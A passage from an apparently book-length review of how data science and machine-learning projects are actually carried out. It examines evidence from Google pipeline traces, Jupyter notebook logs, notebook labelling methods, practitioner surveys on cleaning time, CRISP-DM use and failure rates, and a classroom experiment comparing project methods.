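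3. every later step that used the trained model, such as testing or deploying it, except steps that lead to another training run.

If the foundry's pipeline trains a model every night on the last two days of records, Tuesday's model uses data from Monday and Tuesday, and Wednesday's uses data from Tuesday and Wednesday, so Tuesday's data belong to both graphlets. Wednesday's training might start from Tuesday's finished model, but the third rule keeps Wednesday's training out of Tuesday's graphlet. The researchers can now examine what happened to each model, although adding up the work in all the graphlets would count some of the data work twice.

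Training took about 20% of the computing time according to the paper's introduction, though its detailed breakdown gives the share only as under a third. Checking and analysing data and models took about 35%, and importing data about 22%. Because these figures measure computing time, they can't confirm or refute what practitioners say in surveys about their own time. An engineer might write a check in ten minutes that then runs for hours every night.

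About half of the pipelines included steps that could block a deployment if the data contained errors or the model performed badly. CRISP-ML(Q) requires every retrained model to pass evaluation before it replaces the old one. The other half of the pipelines apparently didn't automate this evaluation, though their teams may have tested the models another way.

Google's pipelines updated their models seven times a day on average, but most trained only one model a day. A few very busy pipelines can raise an average this much. At Google, 1.12% of the pipelines updated their models more than 100 times a day, and some trained close to a thousand models daily. The engineer who told Shankar and colleagues about retraining daily was therefore more typical than the average suggests.

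### Models that never went live

Only about one retraining in four led to a deployment. Elsewhere, the paper gives the share of undeployed models as about 80%, which implies one in five. By either figure, most retrained models never replaced the live one. Interviewees had described cancelled releases, but they could not have supplied the overall rate.

Xin and colleagues regard most of the computing behind the undeployed models as potentially wasted, and they looked for what kept those models from being deployed. New data or code did not seem to be making models fail their checks, since undeployed models followed such changes no more often than deployed ones did. For example, the training code was the same as for the previous model in 84.6% of undeployed cases and 83.8% of deployed ones. Some types of model were deployed more often than others, but type alone was a poor predictor of deployment.

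Another possible cause is a limit on how often a pipeline may deploy. Xin and colleagues think this very unlikely, because a model took 168 hours (seven days) to train on average, while deployments were about 40 hours apart. That argument is weak, because pipelines can train several models at once. If training takes seven days and a new run starts every day, one finishes every day.

Xin and colleagues also mention that many pipelines trained several models on the same data to compare them. A pipeline that trains four candidates every night and deploys the best one will also have a deployment rate of one in four, even though the other three were needed for the comparison. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the records to tell exactly which undeployed models were wasteful.

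A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) predicted whether a model would be deployed with a balanced accuracy of 80%, using only information available before training began. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for deployed and undeployed models, so guessing would score 50%. By skipping the runs least likely to lead to a deployment, Google could have saved half of the computing spent on undeployed models without losing any deployments. But a team that skipped those runs might also lose models it needed for comparison.

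### Repairs and exploration in a notebook

Much of the work in a notebook also leaves no visible result. For *Observing Fine-Grained Changes in Jupyter Notebooks During Development Time*, Titov, Grotov and colleagues (2025) wrote a plug-in for the notebook program Jupyter that saved a cell's code each time somebody ran the cell. They recruited 11 students and nine professionals, who spent up to a day on one or two set tasks. One was to clean and analyse records from an imaginary social network, and the other was to train a model that sorts notebook cells by what their code does. The plug-in recorded over 100 hours of work and 9,207 cell runs.

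In 39% of cases, participants immediately re-ran the cell they had just run. Titov and colleagues compared the code before and after each of these 3,573 re-runs. On average, participants had changed only about 13% of the cell, and more than a fifth of the outputs before a re-run were error messages. The researchers also labelled the purpose of each change. Fixing, editing or cleaning code made up 72.2% of the labels, and exploration, such as displaying a variable or drawing a plot, made up 14.1%. Most of the rest were additions of new code or re-runs with no change.

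Titov and colleagues conclude that notebook users take advantage of the quick feedback mainly for debugging, although many people think of notebooks as a tool for exploration. But the largest label, at 45.1%, was "edit code", which covers adjustments that might produce a better result. An analyst at the foundry who raises the threshold for calling a casting defective, just to see what happens, would be editing code under this scheme, though most people would call it exploring. Without "edit code", the share for code repairs and tidying falls to 27.1%.

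The figures also exclude the 61% of moves that led to a different cell, and somebody who wants to look at the data in a new way may well open a new cell. When Titov and colleagues sorted all the logged work by type instead of purpose, data exploration accounted for 29.8% of it.

The purpose labels are unreliable too. The researchers labelled 400 changes themselves and had the language model GPT-4o label the full set. GPT-4o's labels included at least one of the final, corrected labels for only 55% of those 400 changes. The logs are good evidence that people make many small repairs, but not that exploration is rare.

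In the logs, loading data was most common early on and modelling towards the end, as the process models would suggest. But participants prepared and explored data throughout, as the CRISP-DM guide allows. The tasks could not test the business understanding phase, because the researchers had already chosen the problem, the data and the scoring rule.

### What a saved notebook leaves out

Logs like these are rare, but people have published millions of finished notebooks. Ramasamy, Sarasua and colleagues (2022), in *Workflow analysis of data science code in public GitHub repositories*, had five data science experts label the 9,678 code cells in 470 of these notebooks. The main purpose was exploring data in 29.75% of the cells and preparing it in 23.5%, together just over half.

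This is a share of cells, not of time, so a cell that prints the first five rows of a table counts as much as one that trains a model all night. The experts also found that 24% of the cells did more than one kind of work. *Visualising data science workflows to support third-party notebook comprehension*, a later analysis of the same notebooks, points out that the labels do not show the order of the work within such a cell.

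The order of the cells on the page may also differ from the order in which somebody ran them. Siddik, Li and Bezemer (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook*, cite a finding that about 36% of notebooks on GitHub were not run in linear order. Jupyter numbers each cell by its latest run, so the number doesn't show how often somebody ran the cell before that. Titov and colleagues' participants created 1,930 cells and deleted 730 during the sessions, and nobody could have discovered the deletions from the finished notebooks.

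Successive versions of a notebook preserve more of its history. In *Code Code Evolution*, Raghunandan, Roy and colleagues (2022) followed 2,574 notebooks through 26,474 versions on GitHub and scored them on a scale from exploring data to explaining results. According to Titov and colleagues' summary, 15.1% of the notebooks went from mostly exploring to mostly explaining, and 2.1% went the other way. This is consistent with Parnas and Clements' advice to tidy up work for readers.

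But people choose which versions to upload, and Raghunandan and colleagues acknowledge that some don't upload every attempt. Titov and colleagues cite a study of ordinary programming in which 37% of changes never reached the stored versions.

### A transition matrix

Researchers can check whether people work through the phases in order by turning a notebook into a sequence of steps and counting the moves between them. A transition matrix is a table of these moves in which each row is a current step, each column is a next step, and each entry is the share of moves from the row's step that lead to the column's step. Ramasamy and colleagues used this method, which assumes that the next step depends only on the current one.

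An analyst at the foundry might write nine cells in this order: load, prepare, understand, prepare, model, evaluate, prepare, model, evaluate. "Prepare" appears three times and leads once to "understand" and twice to "model", so its row contains 1/3 for "understand" and 2/3 for "model".

| From | To load | To understand | To prepare | To model | To evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
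| Understand | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prepare | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Evaluate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The columns follow the order of a typical process model, so any entry to the left of the diagonal is a backward move. Two of the analyst's eight moves were backward, one from "prepare" to "understand" and the other from "evaluate" to "prepare".

Now suppose somebody else labels the "understand" cell "prepare". Either label is reasonable, because the cell might both plot the sand temperatures and drop the zeros. The sequence becomes load, prepare, prepare, prepare, model, evaluate, prepare, model, evaluate, which has only one backward move in eight. The project now looks half as iterative, even though the analyst did the same work.

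What a saved notebook shows also depends on how the analyst edits it. If the analyst had changed the existing cells for preparing, modelling and evaluating instead of adding three cells at the end, the saved notebook would contain six cells and five moves, with no sign that the analyst had returned to the data after evaluating the model. A log of every run would include that return.

### Three ways of labelling the same code

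Researchers use software when they have thousands of notebooks to label. *The Art and Practice of Data Science Pipelines* (Biswas, Wardat and Rajan, 2022) compared 71 published descriptions of data science work with 105 notebooks from Kaggle, a site that hosts data science competitions, and 21 larger projects. The descriptions contained 11 stages in total, but only six appeared in the notebooks, and deployment was not one of them. The missing stages are not surprising, because competition organisers choose the problem and supply the data, and entrants don't have to keep a model running afterwards.

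To identify the stages in the notebooks, Biswas and colleagues listed about 400 function names and assigned each to a stage. Lacroix, Precioso and colleagues (2026) tested this list in *Using Small Language Models to Reverse-Engineer Machine Learning Pipelines Structures* and found that it covered 4,975 (30.66%) of the 16,225 instructions they extracted from the notebooks. Much of the rest was ordinary data preparation that doesn't call a named function. For example, an analyst can drop every temperature of zero by writing a condition in square brackets, and this method would miss that step.

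Lacroix and colleagues compared the list with a classifier trained on notebooks that Ramasamy and colleagues' experts had labelled, and with a small language model that received the code and a definition of each step. They applied all three methods to notebooks kept out of the classifier's training and compared the results with the experts' labels.

The experts found data preparation, which here included exploration, in about 63% of the cells. The figure was about 28% with the function list and about 83% with the language model.

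| | Experts | Function list | Trained classifier | Small language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the share of cells containing each step | – | −10.5 points | −3.2 points | +6.4 points |
| Moves between steps | 1,682 | 789 | 1,511 | 1,728 |
| Error in the chance of going from evaluation to data preparation | – | +27 points | +20 points | +30 points |

All three methods differed significantly from the experts in how common the steps were and in how people moved between them. The language model came closest to the right number of moves but often got the kind of move wrong. All three greatly exaggerated how often people went straight from evaluating a model to preparing data, so a researcher who used any of them could conclude that data scientists go back to their data after a test more often than they do.

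The trained classifier was the most accurate overall, but it was trained and tested on labels from the same experts, so it might do worse on notebooks labelled by other people. Titov and colleagues used a classifier trained on these labels to sort their own logs by type of work, so some of their findings also depend on it.

Two methods can also produce similar totals while disagreeing about individual notebooks. Lacroix and colleagues looked for a typical sequence of stages in 104 of the Kaggle notebooks. They found it in 64 using the function list and in 62 using the language model, but eight notebooks matched under only one method.

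Even the name of a step affected the labels. Lacroix and colleagues replaced one name at a time with a synonym, such as "data cleaning" for "data preparation", and left the definitions alone. About 82% of the pairs of versions produced significantly different labels.

The researchers also had to merge some steps to compare methods with different categories. They combined exploring and preparing data into one step, as happened to the foundry's notebook when "understand" became "prepare". This removes any record of movement between the two, which is a serious loss because in Titov and colleagues' analysis task, 61% of the moves between different cells were between or within these two steps.

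More accurate software would solve only part of the problem. *NOTRIX* (Su, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for comparing hundreds of notebooks, points out that identical code can serve different purposes. A plot of sand temperatures is exploration if the analyst has just received the data, but evaluation if the analyst wants to know why the model failed on a batch of castings. Somebody who sees only that cell can't tell which it is.

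### Counting people or counting attempts

On OpenML, a website for sharing machine-learning experiments, each record already lists the data and model used. *Demystifying a Dark Art* (Lee, 2020) analysed 475,297 attempts by 295 users at 793 tasks, after excluding attempts by automated accounts and the site's own developers, which made up about 94% of all records. Two of its four authors also worked on the Google study. The remaining users still averaged about 1,600 attempts each, far more than most people would set up by hand.

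The most popular type of model depends on whether one counts users or attempts. About 68% of users had tried a random forest, but it appeared in only 32% of attempts. A support vector machine, which separates groups of examples with a boundary, appeared in 47% of attempts, but only 24% of users had tried one. A few people who run automatic searches can therefore make a method look much more widely used than it is.

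About 81% of the users had run a model without preparing the data first. Many of the datasets on the site were already fairly clean, so this doesn't mean that the users neglected data preparation in general. For the same reason, records from such sites can't show how much preparation a company's data would need.

Lee and colleagues also compared people who changed their models by hand with people who automated the search. Those who worked by hand wasted fewer attempts, but the automated searches covered more options and achieved better results overall. To account for task difficulty, the researchers compared each user's results with those of others on the same task. But they judged each user by their best score, which tends to rise with the number of attempts even if the later models are no better. More skilled users may also have been more likely to automate.

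### Analyses that never reach the paper

Published papers record even less of the work behind them. *How Developers Iterate on Machine Learning Workflows* (2018) tried to infer repeated attempts from papers by counting the types of model they mentioned and the settings their authors had adjusted. A paper that compares three types of model must have involved at least three attempts, but readers won't know about a fourth that the authors left out.

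For *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured*, Liu, Althoff and Heer (2020) read nine published studies and their analysis scripts, then interviewed an author of each study about these omissions. All nine analyses contained feedback loops, in which a later result led the researcher to change an earlier decision. In one case, a loose filter had let through poor data, and the team discovered the strange results two years into the project.

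Liu and colleagues counted 52 instances in which the researchers had tried an analysis and left it out of the paper. The researchers omitted 15 of these analyses because the results were not the ones they wanted, 16 because they had decided that the method was wrong, and five because the alternative had given much the same answer. The rest involved social pressures or difficulties in explaining the result. One interviewee, a second author, said that many decisions about the manuscript had gone against their wishes.

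Some omissions are harmless, but choosing an analysis for its result makes false discoveries more likely. Each decision multiplies the number of possible analyses, so nine decisions with three options each allow 3⁹, or 19,683. The median among the nine studies was 1,632 possible analyses. A reader who sees only the chosen result can't tell how much of it is luck, as with the best of 20 models that guess at random.

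The interviewees were academic scientists, mostly junior, and few if any had a model to deploy. Liu and colleagues warn against using their counts to estimate how common each practice is. Their study still helps in judging traces, because they found that the scripts did not always contain the full history of an analysis. The interviewees described some of the missing attempts, but others may have left no evidence.

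### Meetings, reasons and abandoned ideas

The largest gaps in these traces are in the work done before anyone writes code. None of the notebook studies has a label for agreeing on an aim with a business department, and the Google traces begin when data enters a pipeline. A researcher with only these records might conclude that projects skip business understanding, when the software could not record it.

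Some decisions also leave the code unchanged. For example, colleagues talked the data scientist on the car-loan project out of "correcting" the applicants' salaries, and a log of his notebook would not have recorded the conversation.

Studies of traces can also exclude failed projects. Xin and colleagues studied only pipelines that had deployed at least one model. Raghunandan and colleagues required at least four versions of a notebook, so they missed ideas that people abandoned quickly. Both studies cover far more work than interview studies do, but neither can show how many projects reach deployment.

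Researchers can recover some of the missing reasons by asking people about their own records, as Liu and colleagues did with the scripts. At Google, the owners of a few dozen pipelines could have said whether particular undeployed models had failed a check, performed worse than another candidate or been forgotten.

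## Surveys of time use, methods and project failure

People usually rely on surveys to learn about the meetings and abandoned projects that software doesn't record. Articles and sales material repeat three claims in particular: data scientists spend 80% of their time cleaning data, most teams use CRISP-DM, and 85% or 90% of projects fail. The evidence for all three is weaker than their popularity suggests.

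### Where the 80% came from

The usual source for the first claim is CrowdFlower's *2016 Data Scientist report* (2016). CrowdFlower asked data scientists which task they spent the most time on. Cleaning and organising data was the top answer, chosen by 60% of respondents, and another 19% chose collecting datasets, for a total of 79%. According to Guess's *Survey Shows Data Scientists Spend Most of Their Time Cleaning Data*, *Forbes* then reported that data scientists spend 60% of their time cleaning and organising data and 19% collecting it. *Forbes* had misreported the percentage of respondents as the percentage of time spent.

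The share of data scientists who name a task as their most time-consuming can differ greatly from the share of time they spend on it. Suppose ten data scientists each spend 30% of their time cleaning data, 25% modelling, 25% in meetings and 20% collecting data. All ten would name cleaning, so CrowdFlower's chart would show 100% for a task that takes up 30% of their time.

Only about 80 people answered the survey. CrowdFlower also had a commercial interest in the result, because it sold access to workers who collect, clean and label data, as ADTmag's *Data Scientists Love Jobs, Dislike What They Do Most* (2016) points out. ADTmag correctly gave the 60% as a share of respondents, but wrote that they spent "most of their time" cleaning data, which would mean more than half. CrowdFlower had asked only which task took longest.

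The 80% figure is older than the survey. CrowdFlower's report attributes an estimate of up to 80% to the *New York Times*, whose 2014 article gave a range of 50 to 80% based on interviews and expert estimates. The rule of thumb in the CRISP-DM guide, from 2000, adds up to at least 70% for data understanding and data preparation together. The misreading may have spread easily because it matched what people in the field already believed.

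### How the question changes the answer

CrowdFlower's survey results varied with the wording of its questions. *CrowdFlower 2015 DATA SCIENTIST REPORT* (Durusau, 2015) noted that 66.7% of 153 respondents put cleaning and organising data among their two most time-consuming tasks. In 2017, the company combined collecting, labelling, cleaning and organising data into one option, and 51% chose it. In 2016, 82% had chosen the nearest equivalent options, and the work can hardly have changed that much in a year.

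Respondents to other surveys reported their shares of time directly. Kaggle (2018) collected 23,859 responses in one week. One reading of the results gives about 11% of project time for gathering data and 15% for cleaning it, or 26% in all. Business Over Broadway's *How do Data Professionals Spend their Time on Data Science Projects* (2019) uses the same survey but gives about 40% for the two tasks. Missing answers could explain the difference. For example, if 65% of people answered and their average was 40%, counting everyone else as zero would give 0.65 × 40% = 26%.

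Respondents to a 2020 survey by Anaconda, which distributes software for data scientists, reported spending 45% of their time preparing data, with 19% going to loading and 26% to cleaning. TechCentral.ie's *Data drudgery persists for data scientists* (2020) reports that 2,360 people took part. Anaconda's *2022 State of Data Science* (2022) gives a lower share for preparation and cleansing, 37.75%, but it also counts reporting and presentation, at 16.2%. The 2020 tasks (loading, cleaning, visualisation and three kinds of work on models) add up to 100% without that category. Excluding it from the 2022 total gives 37.75/83.8, or 45%, the same share as in 2020.

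The most careful of these surveys is Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues' *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024). In early 2022, they asked 188 practitioners in 25 countries to divide a project's effort among seven phases, with answers required to total 100%. Data collection received 16% and pre-processing 18%. Problem understanding, at 17%, took about as much effort as either. An even split would give each phase 14%, so some respondents may have spread the effort evenly because they didn't remember.

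| Survey | Figure | Tasks included | What the percentage measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdFlower, 2016 | 79% | Collecting, cleaning, organising | People who named one of these as their longest task |
| Kaggle, 2018 | 26% or 40% | Gathering, cleaning | Project time |
| Anaconda, 2020 | 45% | Loading, cleaning | Working time |
| Kalinowski and colleagues, 2022 | 34% | Collection and pre-processing, including labelling and choosing features | Project effort |
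| Anaconda, 2022 | 38% | Preparation, cleansing | Working time |

The boundaries between tasks are also unclear to survey respondents. An hour spent plotting sand temperatures and removing the zeros is as hard to classify as the notebook cell that does it. Counting everything except modelling makes it even easier to reach 80%. Munson, in *A Study on the Importance of and Time Spent on Different Modeling Steps*, found that building models took only 14% of the time on a typical project. The other 86% includes work on the results as well as on the data.

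None of the surveys that asked about time supports an average of 80%, though some people may still spend that much. In a survey for Xplenty, which sells a data-preparation service, 30% of business intelligence professionals said they spent between 50 and 90% of their time cleaning data (BigDATAwire, 2015). All these figures rely on respondents' memory and predate coding agents that could do much of the cleaning.

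### Polls on CRISP-DM

The claim that most teams use CRISP-DM goes back to polls on KDnuggets, a website for data professionals. In KDnuggets' *What main methodology are you using for data mining* (2002), CRISP-DM received 96 of 189 votes, or 51%. Its share was 42% of 170 votes in Piatetsky-Shapiro's *Poll Results* (2004), 42% in KDnuggets' *Poll Results* (2007), and 43% of 200 votes in KDnuggets' *CRISP-DM, still the top methodology for analytics, data mining, or data science* (2014). CRISP-DM was the most popular answer in all four polls, but it had a majority only in the first.

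The voters were individual readers who chose to take part, so the polls can't show what share of teams used each method. The next poll, run in 2020 by datascience-pm.com, a site about managing data science projects, had a similar problem. Nearly half of its 109 respondents used CRISP-DM, but people who visit such a site are probably more interested in process models than most practitioners are. The site's guide *CRISP DM for Data Science 2025* (2024) still presented this poll.

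Surveys that recruited people outside KDnuggets got very different results. *Exploring Project Management Methodologies Used Within Data Science Teams* (Saltz, Hotz and colleagues, 2018) found that 82% of the data scientists surveyed followed no explicit process, whereas nobody chose "none" in the 2014 KDnuggets poll. Much of the difference may come from the answer options. KDnuggets asked for people's main methodology and offered "my own" as an answer, which 27.5% chose. Someone who improvises could choose that answer and still truthfully tell Saltz and colleagues that they follow no explicit process.

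The 82% figure from Saltz and colleagues has also changed in retelling. The abstract of *The evolution of CRISP-DM for Data Science* reports it as the share of teams that use no process model, but the survey counted people, several of whom might work on the same team. The abstract gives the figure right after stating that most projects fail to deliver the expected value, though the figure doesn't show that lacking a process makes projects fail.

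Martinez, Viles and Olaizola (2022) recruited 237 professionals through LinkedIn in September 2021 for *A survey study of success factors in data science projects*. Only about a quarter had heard of CRISP-DM, and about 14% had used it. The figure for the Agile Data Science Lifecycle, which organises the work in short cycles, was 45%. Only 25% of respondents said they usually followed any methodology, which is a stricter measure than having used one.

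The 25% figure for methodology users depends on how one counts. Another 29% of respondents said that whether they used one depended on the project, and roughly a quarter gave no answer. Among those who did answer, about 70% followed a methodology at least sometimes. Martinez and colleagues instead take the missing answers to suggest that the true share of users may be below 25%.

None of these surveys checked what people did. At the Northern European bank, project teams kept the main phases of CRISP-DM but merged some and added their own reviews. A member of one of those teams could reasonably tick "CRISP-DM" or "my own". A team that has never heard of CRISP-DM may still agree on a business aim, prepare data, train a model and evaluate it. To find out whether teams follow CRISP-DM, a survey would have to ask about the tasks in it, such as whether the team wrote a monitoring plan before deployment.

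### Asking about practices instead of names

In *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning* (2020), Serban, van der Blom and colleagues collected 29 recommended practices from research papers, blogs and company documents. They then asked 313 practitioners how far their teams had adopted each one, on a four-level scale from "not at all" to "completely".

The three most widely adopted practices were, in order, expressing the aim of training in a metric that is easy to measure and understand, sharing that aim within the team, and keeping versions of data, models, settings and training code. The three least adopted, starting with the lowest, were giving each feature an owner and recording why the model uses it, removing unused features, and running automated regression tests. Teams therefore agree on a metric more often than they keep track of the model's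 features. A metric that is easy to measure can also be the wrong one, as 97% accuracy was for the factory.

Larger teams and technology companies had adopted more of the practices. Research organisations had adopted fewer, but the gap mostly disappeared when Serban and colleagues left out practices related to deployment. A low score does not necessarily mean poor work, since a team that never deploys a model has no use for automatic rollbacks.

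Serban and colleagues also asked about four benefits, such as software quality, and tried to predict them from the practices. Four practices accounted for 98% of the variation in answers about team effectiveness. On responses set aside for testing, a similar model accounted for 63%, and more flexible models for up to 85%. But respondents had answered nearly the same question twice, because one of the four practices was collaborating with team members from other disciplines and the benefit was that experts with different skills collaborate efficiently. Serban and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceived effects and have not shown that these match actual ones.

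### What counts as a failed project

Many papers about project methods open with a failure rate. Martinez and colleagues cite the news site VentureBeat for the claim that 87% of data science projects never reach production, and *Current approaches for executing big data science projects* cites the same article. Neither paper explains how the projects were counted.

Martinez and colleagues add that 77% of businesses find adopting big data and AI a challenge, that 70% of companies report little or no impact from AI, and that the research firm Gartner expected 80% of analytics insights to fail to deliver business outcomes by 2022. They call all of these low success rates for projects, but only the 87% is about projects. The 77% and 70% are about companies, and a company can find AI challenging and still complete every project it starts. Gartner's 80% is a forecast about insights.

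The 85% version usually traces back to another Gartner forecast, from 2018, that 85% of AI projects would deliver erroneous outcomes through 2022 because of bias in the data, the algorithms or the teams managing them. Gartner was predicting outcomes rather than counting them, and a project can produce some erroneous results without failing. In a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, Ryseff, De Bruhl and Newberry repeated other people's figures when they wrote that "by some estimates" more than 80% of AI projects fail. Their own research consisted of interviews with 65 experienced data scientists and engineers, which are useful for finding causes but can't establish a failure rate.

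*The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by the NANDA project at MIT, found that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Many news stories turned this into "95% of AI pilots fail". According to the report, 60% of organisations had evaluated an AI tool built for their particular needs, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into production. So 95% of all organisations had no such tool in production, but among those that ran a pilot, the share was 75% (15 out of 20).

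The choice of denominator matters even more when someone counts models. If a company runs ten projects, trains 50 candidate models in each, and deploys one model from each of six projects, then 60% of its projects reach deployment but only 1.2% of its models do.

| What is counted | Total | Deployed | Share deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate models | 500 | 6 | 1.2% |
| Projects | 10 | 6 | 60% |

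At this company, 98.8% of models never reach production. If each project had trained 100 candidates to find a better one, the share of models deployed would halve, but the company would be no less successful. Google's rate of roughly one deployment for every four retrainings is a third kind of measure, because it covers only pipelines that had already deployed a model.

Deployment is also an imperfect measure of success. Three of the six deployed models might save no money. One of the other four projects might have ended after a two-week feasibility study served its purpose by showing that the data were inadequate. Another might have produced recommendations that the company followed, as the foundry's researchers hoped their project would.

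Kalinowski and colleagues give a better-documented figure. They asked practitioners how many projects they had worked on and how many of those had gone into production, and about 45% had. Any projects still under way would lower this share. Large projects would count several times if several team members responded, which would raise the share if companies put more people on projects that are going well. The figure is therefore rough, but it comes from people counting their own projects, and it is about three times the 13% implied by VentureBeat's claim.

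### Difficult phases and unmonitored models

Kalinowski and colleagues also asked which phases were most important and most difficult, and problem understanding came first on both, ahead of data collection. When they asked what most often makes a project fail, 22% of the 139 answers concerned understanding the problem, 9% data quality and 7% managing expectations. These answers support CRISP-DM's emphasis on its first phase, but they don't show that following CRISP-DM prevents misunderstandings of the problem. People who build models may also find it easier to blame an unclear request than their own work.

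Many teams documented requirements poorly. The most common place to record them was a notebook (37% of respondents), and 17% said their teams did not document them at all.

On average, respondents reported that their organisations monitored about 39% of the models they had deployed. A third of respondents chose the lowest range, under 20%, while 19% chose the highest, over 80%. The 39% is an average of people's answers, although Kalinowski and colleagues describe it as a share of models. If one engineer monitors both of two models and another monitors none of 98, their answers average 50%, but together they monitor only 2% of the models. The survey of 188 practitioners by Zimelewicz and colleagues appears to be the same one, so their finding that most models went unmonitored is not independent confirmation.

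The results are less precise than the reported intervals suggest. Kalinowski and colleagues report that 53.6% of 174 respondents used Scrum's short work cycles, with a 95% confidence interval of 53.3 to 53.8%. For a random sample of that size, the interval would run from about 46 to 61%. They drew 1,000 artificial samples from their data and seem to have calculated how precisely they knew the average of those samples. That interval narrows as the computer draws more samples, even with no new respondents. The respondents weren't a random sample in any case. Many came from the researchers' partner companies, and 72 of the 175 who gave a country were in Brazil.

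### Comparing machine learning with other software

Most of these surveys include only people who work with data or machine learning, so they can't show which difficulties are specific to that work. Wan, Xia and colleagues included a comparison group in *How does Machine Learning Change Software Development Practices*. They interviewed 14 developers in China and drew up 80 statements about how machine learning might differ from other software, then cut the list to 31 with the help of focus groups. They then asked 342 practitioners, 98 working on machine learning and 244 on other software, to rate each statement for the product they worked on.

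Each person described only their own work, which is a better design than asking people whether machine learning is different. The two groups differed significantly on 13 of the 31 statements. Machine-learning practitioners were less likely to agree that they could plan their tasks accurately or that they had a clear roadmap for building their software. They agreed more strongly that data processing was important to success and that the available data limited what their software could do.

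The differences were mostly modest. Wan and colleagues measured them with Cliff's delta, which pairs every member of one group with every member of the other. It is the share of pairs in which the first person agrees more, minus the share in which the first person agrees less. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that neither group tends to agree more. It was −0.32 for accurate planning and −0.24 for a clear roadmap. Many people who build ordinary software evidently lack a clear roadmap too, as Parnas and Clements would have expected.

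The survey also contradicted some of the interviewees' claims. The interviewees described requirements as more uncertain in machine learning, but the two groups gave similar answers. They also said that machine-learning teams use automated testing tools less, but machine-learning practitioners reported using them more. These results are notable because the focus groups had already removed most of the statements on which they saw no obvious difference.

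About 74% of respondents were in China, which limits how far the findings apply. The invitation also said the survey was about how machine learning changes software development, which may have encouraged people to exaggerate. One result is still relevant to choosing a process model. Machine-learning practitioners were less likely than other developers to say their work required frequent communication with clients (a delta of −0.29), although Martinez and colleagues' respondents ranked describing stakeholders' needs precisely as the most important of 15 factors in a project's success.

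## Controlled experiments on methods, guidance and AI assistance

In the survey by Saltz, Hotz and colleagues, 85% of respondents thought a better process would improve their team's results. To find out whether they are right, researchers have to compare teams that do similar work in different ways. Most of the experiments described here are small. One compares whole project methods, and the rest test narrower aids, such as written guidance and AI assistants, or measure how much skilled analysts differ when nobody tells them what to do.

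### CRISP-DM in the classroom

In *Comparing Data Science Project Management Methodologies via a Controlled Experiment* (2017), Saltz, Shamshurin and Crowston studied 85 master's students on a data science course. The students worked in 16 teams for 12 weeks on a project worth a quarter of their grade. Each of the course's four weekly lab sections had four teams and used a different method.

Every team had the same task of acting as consultants to a hotel chain and finding something useful in about three million customer survey responses. The teams received no specific questions to answer, but they could ask a person playing the client what mattered. They had to request data from a mock IT department, which took one to three days to deliver it.

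One section followed the phases of CRISP-DM and could return to an earlier phase at any time. Another used Kanban, in which a team moves tasks across a board and limits how many can be in each column at once. A third used Scrum, planned its work in two-week cycles, and was told not to change the plan during a cycle. The last section was given no method. Two faculty members graded every project, and the students filled in a questionnaire.

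| Method | Project score (out of 10) | "Would want to work with this team" again (out of 5) | Students who mentioned teamwork or coordination when asked what worked well |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRISP-DM | 8.4 | 4.3 | 44% |
| Kanban | 7.8 | 4.2 | 58% |
| No method | 7 | 3.8 | 15% |
| Scrum | 6.5 | 3.4 | 19% |

The CRISP-DM teams had the best project scores, but Saltz and colleagues call Kanban the most effective method because the students who used it mentioned teamwork more often.

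The causal claim depends most on the comparison between CRISP-DM and no method, which differed by 1.4 points. Saltz and colleagues report significant differences only between Scrum and the two leading methods, so this difference was not significant. That is odd, because Kanban's smaller 1.3-point lead over Scrum was significant, and their test should apply the same threshold to every pair when each group has four teams. Rounding may explain this, since they give the score for "no method" as a whole number.

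Even a significant difference would not show that the method caused it, because each method was used in only one lab section and its effect can't be separated from anything else about that section, such as the teaching. The researchers formed teams at random within each section, but they don't describe assigning students to sections at random. They also don't say whether the graders knew which method a team had used, and they warn that one or two strong students could have affected the results.

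The observations of the teams are at least as useful as the scores. The CRISP-DM teams spent the first four weeks on the client's requirements and the data, and were the last to start coding. They understood the client well but discovered the programming difficulties late, which caused trouble near the deadline. CRISP-DM allowed them to try some code in the first week and return to the requirements afterwards, but they seem to have treated it as a fixed sequence. The Scrum teams started analysing before they knew what the client wanted, and they couldn't estimate how long tasks would take.

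The teams without a method gradually began to work in phases, with several loops, much as CRISP-DM recommends. This supports the descriptive claim, because nobody had told these students to work that way. It also makes the causal claim harder to test, because the two groups ended up working similarly.

In *Exploring How Different Project Management Methodologies Impact Data Science Students*, Saltz, Heckman and Shamshurin (2017) also found Kanban much more effective than Scrum on a semester-long student project. Two of the three researchers worked on both papers, and some of the students may be the same, so this may not be an independent replication.

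### How far students stand in for professionals

Most of the 85 students had two to five years of work experience, usually in IT. About half were at the level of a newly hired data scientist, and the rest were new to the subject. They are reasonable substitutes for junior staff, and the founders of CRISP-DM wanted to help newcomers who were learning by trial and error. Experienced teams already have their own habits and might gain less from a process model, or might be better at deciding when to return to an earlier step.

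The experiment differed from company work more in its project than in its use of students instead of employees. All the data came from one place, no risk reviewer could reject the analysis, and no model went live. At ING, the process models covered gathering data from several places, risk review and deployment least well.

### Better plans, but no clear improvement in the choices

Software can offer more detailed guidance than a process model. In *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments*, Detjen, Finster and colleagues (2026) tested mlguide, a tool they had built. The user describes a problem, including details such as dataset size, and the tool ranks suitable methods using evidence from published research.

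The 18 participants, mostly students, averaged one and a half years of experience with machine learning. They had to plan a model to predict strokes from hospital records. The researchers had put traps in the data. One column recorded whether a patient was alive three months after a stroke, and it was blank for everyone who had not had one. Using this column would be leakage, like using the foundry's repair code.

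Participants first spent about half an hour on the task with any help they liked, including ChatGPT. They arranged steps, such as splitting the data, into a workflow, then answered six questions about which methods to use. After that, they had another half hour to correct their answers with mlguide.

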